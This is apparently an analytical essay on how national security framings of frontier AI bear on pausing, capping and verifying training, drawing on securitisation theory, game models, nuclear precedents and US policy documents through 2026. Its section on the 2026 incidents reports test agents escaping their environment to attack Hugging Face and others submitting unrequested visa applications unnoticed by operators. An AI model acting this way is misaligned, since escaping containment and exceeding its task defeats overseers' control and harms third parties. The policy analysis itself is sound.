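# National security framings of frontier AI and what they imply for pausing, capping and verifying its development

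## What a national security framing is, and what it means to limit AI training

A national security framing of artificial intelligence (AI) is a description that names a threat to a state or its people and uses that threat to justify policy. Strategy papers, bills and diplomatic statements of 2025 and 2026 contain many such descriptions, but their writers disagree about what the threat is. Some fear that a rival state will get ahead. Others fear misuse, for instance by terrorists who want help with a biological weapon. Still others fear loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. This disagreement affects policy because a government has a reason to build faster if it fears a rival's lead, but to slow down or stop if it fears loss of control.

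Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses a narrower definition from Anderljung and colleagues, which covers highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Under this definition, unlike the first, there might be no frontier AI at a given time, and a legislator who adopts it needs a test for danger.

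### Training and the ways of limiting it

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Chips in a data centre process a piece of text, compare the model's output with the text that follows, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers usually go on to further runs, which adjust the weights using scores for the model's attempts at various tasks. These runs also count as training because they make an existing model more capable. A rule that covered only the first run would let a developer keep improving the models it already had.

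Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), regardless of how fast they are performed. Regulators find it convenient because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. It also depends on physical chips with a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, see this as a means of controlling developers that data and algorithms do not offer. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed number of FLOP allows more capable models over time.

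A *pause* is a temporary stop to some or all frontier training. A *cap* is a standing upper limit on training compute or on a named capability, and work below the limit continues. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing some or all frontier development without stopping it. A *prohibition* is a legal ban on building AI above a defined level of capability. The level usually proposed is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Verification* covers the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping to any of these limits.

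The limits require very different checks. For a pause on all large runs, an inspector must establish that the big clusters of chips are idle or busy with something else. For a compute cap, the inspector needs to know how much compute each run used, including runs split between sites. A cap on a capability, like a prohibition, requires an agreed test of what a model can do, preferably one that gives a warning before training ends. Pacing is probably the hardest to check from outside, because slow progress looks much the same whether a developer chose it or ran into difficulties.

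Other measures do not limit training. Limits on release determine whether a developer may offer a model to the public or publish its weights for anyone to download. Limits on access determine who may use the model, and limits on use determine for what purposes. These may be enough for a government worried mainly about misuse, provided that nobody steals the weights. They do much less about the other threats, because a rival can gain an advantage from a model it never releases, and a system can escape its operators' control inside the developer's own data centre. The phrase "restricting frontier AI" is therefore too vague to be useful, since a government can severely restrict public access while its laboratories train as fast as they can.

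### How a subject becomes a matter of security

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of how issues enter security politics, a process they called securitisation. A speaker, typically an official, tells an audience that something it values faces a threat to its existence. If the audience agrees, the speaker gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory and its applications, lists the components: the securitising actor who makes the claim, the referent object (the thing under threat), the referent subject (the thing that threatens), the audience, the context, and the policy that follows.

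Wæver had set out the idea three years before the book, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise or a bet does. An official who applies the word to a development claims a special right to use any means needed to block it. Wæver doubted that environmental problems, for example, would always benefit from being treated as security issues, because the word evokes threat and defence and gives the state the leading role. He also observed that people in power can use the label to gain control over an issue.

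Securitisation theory explains how a community comes to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Calling an official's warning about loss of control over AI a securitising move therefore does not imply that the warning is wrong.

The theory is weakest in its treatment of the audience. Buzan and his co-authors made the audience's acceptance a condition of success but gave few signs by which a researcher could recognise it. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees. Roe, whose work the review discusses, distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for which Tony Blair won the parliamentary vote he needed but failed to win over the British public. The distinction is useful for AI because the documents differ greatly in standing. A statute has at least a formal mandate, while a think-tank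 strategy or an unpassed bill is a claim that still needs an audience to accept it.

Advanced AI may be easy to securitise. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), argues that an abstract threat meets little resistance when the audience has no direct experience that would contradict it. Security agencies can also classify the evidence. The paper's argument applies to warnings about a rival's supposed lead as much as to warnings about AI escaping human control, but it weakens once incidents give the public something to compare the warnings with.

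In the classic cases a state claims additional powers, but with AI the exceptional measure can also be the removal of rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of officials and companies using national security language to oppose regulation. In a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned both that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries. A month later, OpenAI wrote to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was intent on overtaking America by 2030. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails as security policy, because technical advantages spread within months while the loss of safeguards leaves every country exposed. He agrees that AI is a security problem but treats that as a reason to regulate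 it.

Even the words that governments share differ in meaning. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, by measuring which terms appear within fifteen words of each other more often than chance. In the European texts, the word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" (a score of 0.517, where 1 means the words always occur together). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383). In the Chinese texts, "stability" (0.242) was the word most strongly associated with *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from co-occurrence counts, and the American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive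 order, which his successor revoked.

 Their narrower finding is safer: two governments can sign a sentence about "AI safety" and expect different things from it.

The components of securitisation theory provide most of what is needed to compare framings. *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction from E-International Relations, condenses them into security for whom, from what and by whom. For AI, the first question is whether the threat endangers a country's rank, its population, its ruling party or humanity. The next is whether the threat comes from a rival state, misusers or the AI system itself. An AI system is an odd case for the theory, because the country's own firms make it and the exceptional measures fall on them. The policy component becomes the question of what limit on training, if any, follows from the threat. The theory does not cover how anyone could check that the limit is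 kept, so that question requires the study of rivalry between states.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as the problem that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often leave other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coast and seize its trade, whatever the British intended. The British, in turn, saw their own country as the only possible target of Germany's fleet.

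The same structure appears when two states, A and B, each decide whether to start a very large training run or hold back. Jervis used two games to analyse such choices. The table shows how A ranks the outcomes in each game, with 1 as the best. B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| A trains, B holds back | 2 | 1 |
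| Both train | 3 | 3 |
| A holds back, B trains | 4 | 4 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each state does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train and end up with their third choice. In a Stag Hunt, both want mutual restraint most, and the obstacle is fear that the other side will not keep to it. Which game the two states are in depends partly on how they describe the threat. A government that sees superintelligence as a prize will most want to be the only one training it, while one that expects to lose control of it has reason to want mutual restraint most.

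In the Stag Hunt, how much A must trust B depends on the payoffs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if only A trains, 2 if both train, and 0 if only B trains. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from training, so A should hold back only if *p* exceeds 2/3. If being the only one to hold back would be a catastrophe, worth −6, the threshold rises to 8/9. If A could discover B's run early and catch up, so that this outcome is worth 1, the threshold falls to 1/2. Verification can therefore help by giving A grounds for a higher *p* and by reducing the harm to A if B trains anyway.

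Jervis used the American debate over the hydrogen bomb to illustrate the point about how much a state would suffer if a rival got ahead. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. People have the same kind of argument about how long a lead in AI lasts and what a follower would suffer.

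Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build, and Jervis says this omission strongly biased the analysis.

The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a state can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Where it can, a rival may arm for defence without causing alarm. That distinction is hard to draw for AI. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled, and often so alike in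 function, that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and propose that leading states and firms agree on marks, such as distinct hardware, that would set military systems apart.

### Nuclear precedents

Writers on AI take most of their models for handling a dangerous capability from nuclear history, and those models have different implications. Under mutual assured destruction, both sides keep the capability, and neither has a reason to strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. Arms limitation treaties restrict the capability. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range weapons, and under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty they gave up a whole class of missiles. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation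 of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) mainly restricts who may have the capability. It let five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and bound the other members not to acquire any.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, went furthest. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, after which national arsenals would disappear. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it believed the plan would cement American dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. They argue that the NPT succeeded because by then both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from stopping further spread. If the leader in AI proposes a cap at today's level, its rivals may likewise see the cap as an attempt to preserve its lead.

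Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She answers the objection that the technologies differ too much by arguing that the comparison also supplies concepts and warnings and makes it acceptable to discuss radical options. Her sample consists of works that use the analogy, so it can't show that the analogy is right. Many of those works also stress differences between the two cases: private firms dominate AI, software is harder to monitor than fissile material, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Several suggest that controls could focus on chips, as nuclear controls focus on uranium. Baker argues that concentrating inspections on hardware might reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips give off no radiation and because controlling the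 chips that trained a model achieves much less once somebody has released its weights.

### Two claims under the name of AI deterrence

To deter an adversary is to persuade it not to act, by making the action look too harmful to the adversary or unlikely to succeed. "AI deterrence" can mean either that having strong AI deters attack or that threats can deter a rival from building strong AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to discourage any one state's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project, is deterrence in the second sense. The two senses imply opposite policies on training, because a state that expects strong AI to deter attack should build it, while a state that relies on threats wants its rival, and perhaps itself, to stop before reaching it.

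Evidence for one does not support the other. Showing that possession deters would require showing that AI gives a state military power that its adversaries can recognise and fear. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would change much between nuclear powers. He argues that a disarming first strike would be too complex to rely on and impossible to test realistically, and that the defender could respond with decoys and other means of delivery. Even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, AI adds less to deterrence than its advocates hope, and a rival's success in AI is less of a reason to risk a war.

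Anyone claiming that threats can stop a project has to show that the threatening state can find the project, damage it, and convince the rival in advance that it will. In the same collection, Karl Mueller considers how the threatened state could respond. It can harden or hide its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology or letting the rival see its work. The first two protect the project and so weaken any attempt to deter it by threatening sabotage. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, favour threatening retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure as a way for rival AI powers to coexist, which would use deterrence to protect AI development.

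Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government might attack a project because it wrongly expects AGI to neutralise its nuclear forces, and Fearon's argument would not prevent this unless that government had accepted it. Retaliation is also harder after a cyberattack or covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

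## American strategy documents: a lead in AI as a source of security

American policy since January 2025 has rested on primacy, the view that a state is safest when it leads in AI capability. Officials set out this view in five documents over thirteen months. The White House published the first, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July 2025 as a list of federal policy goals under the heading "Winning the Race". The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) followed in November and covers foreign policy as a whole. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration calls the Department of War, signed an AI strategy for the armed forces, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum to its senior leaders. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June to direct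 how the military and the intelligence agencies adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires after each new National Security Strategy, followed in August.

None of the five documents limits how much computation an American developer may use or how capable a model it may train. They differ more on danger and testing.

| Document | Main threats | Provisions on testing, control or training |
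|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Rivals who win the race for dominance; theft; misuse in cyberattacks and weapons | Government evaluation of frontier models in partnership with developers; research on control |
| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Any nation dominant enough to threaten American interests | Research spending to keep the advantage in AI; deregulation |
| Department of War memorandum, January 2026 | Adversaries who adopt military AI faster | Testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove |
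| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Adversaries' AI; theft; suppliers able to switch systems off | Standard test methods for government systems, which must be controllable |
| Science and technology strategy, August 2026 | Technological surprise; theft | Assessments of where to compete and where mutual restraint would serve better |

### A rival's lead, and surprise

American officials mainly want to protect their country's rank. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. In its opening statement, Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The National Security Strategy is more guarded. It rejects global domination as an American aim and promises to stop any other nation from becoming dominant enough to threaten the United States. Yet it also lists as a vital interest that American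 technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". American officials can hold both positions by distinguishing technological leadership from domination, but an official in Beijing who reads both documents has little reason to make that distinction, which is how the security dilemma usually starts.

By August 2026 the White House had a further reason for wanting the lead. It placed AI among the technologies whose consequences and timing remain uncertain, and wrote that artificial general intelligence could present "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It concluded that the country should protect itself by leading, because a breakthrough elsewhere is less likely to surprise the leader, and that protection "cannot mean halting technological progress". This reasoning holds if the danger depends on who develops such a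 system first, but if the system itself is dangerous, the leader will face that danger first and with the least warning.

The Action Plan also addresses misuse, since the White House expected that the most powerful models might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Among other measures, the plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use providers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen orders and verify customers. This would make biological weapons harder to build without restricting the training of any model.

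Loss of control comes up only indirectly. The White House conceded in the same plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes a given system's behaviour hard to predict. But it treated this as an obstacle to using AI in defence, and proposed a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), control, and resistance to deliberate manipulation. Someone who feared loss of control could cite the same admission to argue for waiting until the research succeeds.

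### Speed, testing and control

Hegseth went furthest on speed. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk. In AI research, alignment means the match between what a system does and what its designers or users intend. If Hegseth meant the word in this sense, he was telling commanders to field systems that may not do quite what they want. But the Department of War did not define the word, and officials also use it to mean agreement between offices or policies. Later in the memorandum, Hegseth orders a subordinate to ensure that existing AI guidance "aligns with" his directives. The technical reading is more natural in a document about AI models, but the ambiguity makes the sentence weaker evidence of a considered view on AI safety than its critics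 sometimes assume.

Hegseth ordered the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this ability a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. He listed test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into statute. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption, regardless of reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions. But he ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment and no comparable report on failures.

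All this concerns the use of models that private firms have already trained, but it can still affect training. A firm that wants military contracts gains from releasing new models often and from turning a finished training run into a usable product more quickly. The size of that effect is hard to judge because the same firms already compete for far more civilian customers.

NSPM-11 keeps the emphasis on speed and adds more about reliability. Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and told agencies to make frontier models available to their staff without delay. He also required the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had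 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods of testing. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security uses.

These requirements are substantive and hard to reconcile with Hegseth's treatment of testing as an obstacle. But they apply to the systems that the government uses, so they would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control during training, before any agency had bought it.

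NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University reports an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links this clause to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic. The clause is sensible from a commander's point of view, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon in wartime. But it also removes one party who could stop a malfunctioning model, which makes the government's own monitoring more important. On a different issue, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving only lip service to constitutional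 rights and privacy.

For models outside government, the Action Plan relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, so a developer who declines faces no penalty under the plan. The administration moved closer to overseeing the developers themselves only in 2026, with a June order on sharing models and the voluntary White House Accord in September.

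The plan would restrict training in rival countries, though not by American firms. The White House wants to deny foreign adversaries advanced computing, which it regards as essential to the economy and to new military capabilities. It proposes exploring features on advanced chips that reveal which country they are in, increasing inspection of how buyers use the chips, and adding export controls on components of chip-making machines. It also asks the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. The administration thus accepts that a government can restrict training through hardware and check, at least roughly, whether the restriction holds.

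### The policy it replaced

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 29,000 chips would need 100 days to reach that threshold. The order imposed no cap, since a developer who reported a run could go ahead with it. But it gave officials a way to learn who was training the largest models, which they would need to know before they could enforce a cap.

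Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's Action Plan says the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection more to the regulation that reporting might lead to than to reporting itself.

NSM-25, a national security memorandum from October 2024, covered the same agencies as NSPM-11 and also sought American leadership in AI. But it restricted some government uses of AI and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models before release if their developers agreed. Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that the White House complained NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption", but considers the complaint debatable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as prioritizing speed of adoption over cautious governance, which previously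 came first.

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted the United States to lead in AI. In his farewell address of January 2025, which Abiri quotes, Biden warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. The administrations disagreed about whether the government of the leading country also needs to know what its own companies are training.

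### The argument in four premises

Officials do not set out the case for primacy step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Greater AI capability gives a state a lasting advantage.
2. The rival will not stop, whatever the United States does.
3. The United States can keep its lead.
4. Limits on American training would cost more security than they bring.

If all four are true, the United States should not limit its own training. Each can be disputed, and some have stronger evidence than others.

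**Capability and advantage.** AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* presents a strong version of the first premise, in which the nation that achieves a decisive breakthrough could gain a permanent lead, much as the Assyrians' mastery of iron extended their influence over their neighbours. On this view, if China made the breakthrough first, its methods of surveillance and censorship would spread across the world.

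*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) rejects the idea of a race with one finish line and one winner, arguing that the United States and China are following different paths to leadership in AI. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes offers a framework of the mechanisms by which either country might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. According to CNAS (2026), he also thinks that AGI's effect on their rivalry has received much less rigorous attention than the prospect of achieving AGI. Stokes's framework cannot refute the first premise, but it does mean that the step from capability to power needs an argument.

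The administration's own documents give another reason for doubt. The White House's Action Plan says the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and not necessarily the availability of models. Hegseth likewise calls adoption rates a decisive variable. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* warns that Washington could win on benchmarks and chips yet lose the contest to spread AI safely through the economy. If adoption matters most, a few extra months at the frontier of training are worth less, and a limit on training would sacrifice less.

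A defender can answer that organisations can only adopt what somebody has trained, and that in some fields, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, a better model is useful almost at once. That is enough for a temporary advantage. A lasting one would probably require the lead to reinforce itself, because AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Officials do not make this argument in any of the five documents, although it would strengthen their case considerably if it were true. An advantage in software may still fall short of military dominance over a nuclear-armed state, for the reasons Fearon gave.

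Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. Some evidence suggests that China would continue development during such a pause. Abiri describes a similar race narrative in Beijing, where Xi Jinping urged officials in April 2025 to master advanced chips and foundational software. When China issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri admits that the evidence on Chinese motives is circumstantial, because outsiders cannot observe the government's deliberations.

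*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats China's decision to race or hold back as less fixed. The decision will depend partly on how China's leaders judge the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, and American export controls can change that difficulty. A US policy of racing may therefore help cause China to race, which is the behaviour that justifies the policy.

The second premise could mean that China would keep training if the United States stopped alone, which is plausible, and nothing in these sources counts strongly against it. It could also mean that China would keep training even under an agreement that bound both countries and that each could check. Only this stronger claim rules out a mutual limit, and evidence that China competes while the United States competes does not support it. Nicholson's railway memorandum had the same gap in its argument.

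In its August 2026 strategy, the White House accepts mutual restraint in some fields, saying that it can deny rivals an advantage and save American resources, as with the bans on chemical and biological weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space. It also says that the United States must stay ready in case others break their word. The Soviet Union did so after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, secretly running a large weapons programme for years. The White House tells officials to assess where restraint would serve American interests, but it names AI as a field in which to lead.

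A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Abiri points out that performance gaps between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to trade permanent safety for temporary speed. But these gaps don't measure how long the lead is. A follower may need a month or a year to close the last two points, and score gaps tend to shrink on any test as the leader nears full marks. The comparison also predates the models of 2026.

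The Action Plan is better evidence that officials themselves expect a short lead. In it, the White House justifies testing American frontier models partly because their risks are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will possess "in the near future", which is hard to reconcile with expecting a long lead.

Defenders of primacy can reply that the lead depends less on secrecy than on chips. The United States and its allies hold near-monopolies on many components and processes in chip-making, so export controls could slow a rival even if it knew exactly how to build the model. In June 2026 the White House also ordered agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. But the administration also encourages developers to publish model weights, hoping that American models will become global standards. Rivals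 can download those weights too, so the policy works against keeping capabilities in the United States, though it may still be worthwhile.

A short lead reduces what the United States gains by racing, as Abiri says, but it also shortens the time American developers could pause alone before others caught up.

Many defenders of American primacy in AI see regulation as the main obstacle. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing European-style rules. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Abiri replies that good regulation often helps innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. He relies largely on research on environmental rules, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

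Abiri's evidence supports something like the reporting rule of 2023, but it can't show that a pause or a cap would do little harm. A duty to test a model or report a training run resembles an environmental standard, and a firm can meet it while continuing to improve its product, but a cap on training compute slows a developer by design when it stops a planned run.

His argument that safeguards improve security is stronger. He expects deregulation to expose a country first to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, then to biological weapons as models guide small groups through making them, and in the long run to AI that nobody can control. The administration has kept more safeguards than his label of "Regulation Sacrifice" suggests, including screening of synthetic DNA and evaluation of frontier models. Leading companies also asked for some of these. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership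 with the federal government, and Anthropic wanted agencies to be able to assess any powerful system rapidly. Much of the disagreement is about whether such measures should be compulsory.

The fourth premise compares two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a limit reduces the probability of a catastrophic AI failure by *a* and raises the probability that a rival overtakes the United States by *b*. Let *F* be the harm from the failure and *R* the harm from being overtaken. The limit improves security if *aF* is greater than *bR*. If the failure would be ten times as harmful as being overtaken, a limit that cuts the probability of failure by one percentage point improves security as long as it raises the chance of being overtaken by less than ten points. In his sentence on alignment, Hegseth in effect claims that *bR* is larger, at least for military adoption. People who give *F* a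 high value because they think a failure could kill everyone will reject that claim, even if they agree with him about China.

Defenders of primacy can still reasonably reply that a limit binding only American developers reduces only the chance that an American developer loses control of a system. If Chinese developers carry on, a system could escape in China instead, and the United States would face it with weaker AI of its own. So *a* may be small for a limit that only the United States adopts, and the fourth premise then depends heavily on the second. Under a limit that both countries kept, *a* would include failures prevented in China, and *b* would depend mostly on the chance that China cheated without being caught.

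## American oversight of frontier models after the incidents of 2026

In the strategy documents, American officials focused mainly on foreign threats. During 2026 they also came to see models built by American companies as a security risk, at first because criminals or foreign states might misuse them, and later because some models had done things that nobody asked for.

The later worry concerns agents, models connected to software tools so they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Over the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other firms later disclosed a series of similar cases. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that these disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent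 researchers had discovered what happened. MeriTalk (2026) describes a milder case, in which agents that Anthropic was testing between May and August submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

The agents acted against their operators' intentions, and in the cases that outsiders discovered, the operators had apparently not noticed. This was not loss of control in the full sense, in which the operators cannot stop the system. The problem still differs from a rival's lead, and a government cannot solve it by restricting exports.

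### The June order and the suspension of foreign access

Trump's first measure, signed on 2 June before the attack on Hugging Face, dealt with misuse. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

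This sequence makes sense if the danger is a model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. Agencies, and then banks or utilities, could use the model to fix their own systems before an attacker could use it to break in. The sequence does little about a model that misbehaves during training, because the access period is tied to release.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days. Less than two weeks before he signed the order, Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A developer can probably fit 30 days into its ordinary launch preparations, but 90 would have been a real delay for any developer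 that took part and a reason for others not to.

Biden's order, since revoked, required developers to report very large training runs, as measured by compute. Trump's order uses measured capability instead, which is closer to the danger, but it gives no official a right to know that a training run is under way. Under one of its clauses, the procedure does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing new models. An agency therefore could not use the procedure to create a licence, though Congress still could by statute.

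The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That suits ordinary hacking but fits poorly when an agent breaks into a computer while its developer is testing it, since nobody may have intended the break-in.

Also in June, foreign nationals temporarily lost access to two of Anthropic's models. Restricting access by nationality is meant to address the fear that foreigners will misuse or copy a model. It does not affect how the developer trains the next one, and limiting use to Americans does not make an agent that acts without instructions any safer.

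### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They accepted responsibility for making their technology behave as intended and promised four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

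1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
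4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

The Accord reaches further into a developer's work than the June order because its first layer covers training as well as release. It also covers agents that act without instructions, which the order barely touched. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the White House had moved from the scrutiny it set up in June towards corporate self-policing. That is right about who inspects. Under the June order the government was to examine the models itself, whereas under the Accord an auditor examines the controls and reports to the company's board. But both arrangements are voluntary, and the June order remains in place.

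The auditor is the most promising part, because an outsider can contradict the developer. Its value depends on details that the signatories left open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they established no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. The Accord also sets no level of capability or risk at which a developer must stop a run, so an auditor could report that the monitoring works even as the monitored model becomes more dangerous.

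The companies set deadlines for some of these promises when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January deadline too. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, which improves on the September text, but it is much harder for them to judge the quality of the audit.

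### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in its non-statutory documents as far as the law permits. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition.

The new name, "Super Intelligence" (SI), refers to AI in general, not specifically to superintelligence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), describes an "SI agent" as typically consisting of at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools. Many existing products meet that description. The renaming sets no new threshold of danger, but it makes discussions of limits on AI harder to follow. An American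 official who promises leadership in Super Intelligence may mean better chatbots and faster weather forecasts, while a foreign reader may see a bid for something that could overwhelm every other state.

### The Super Intelligence Force

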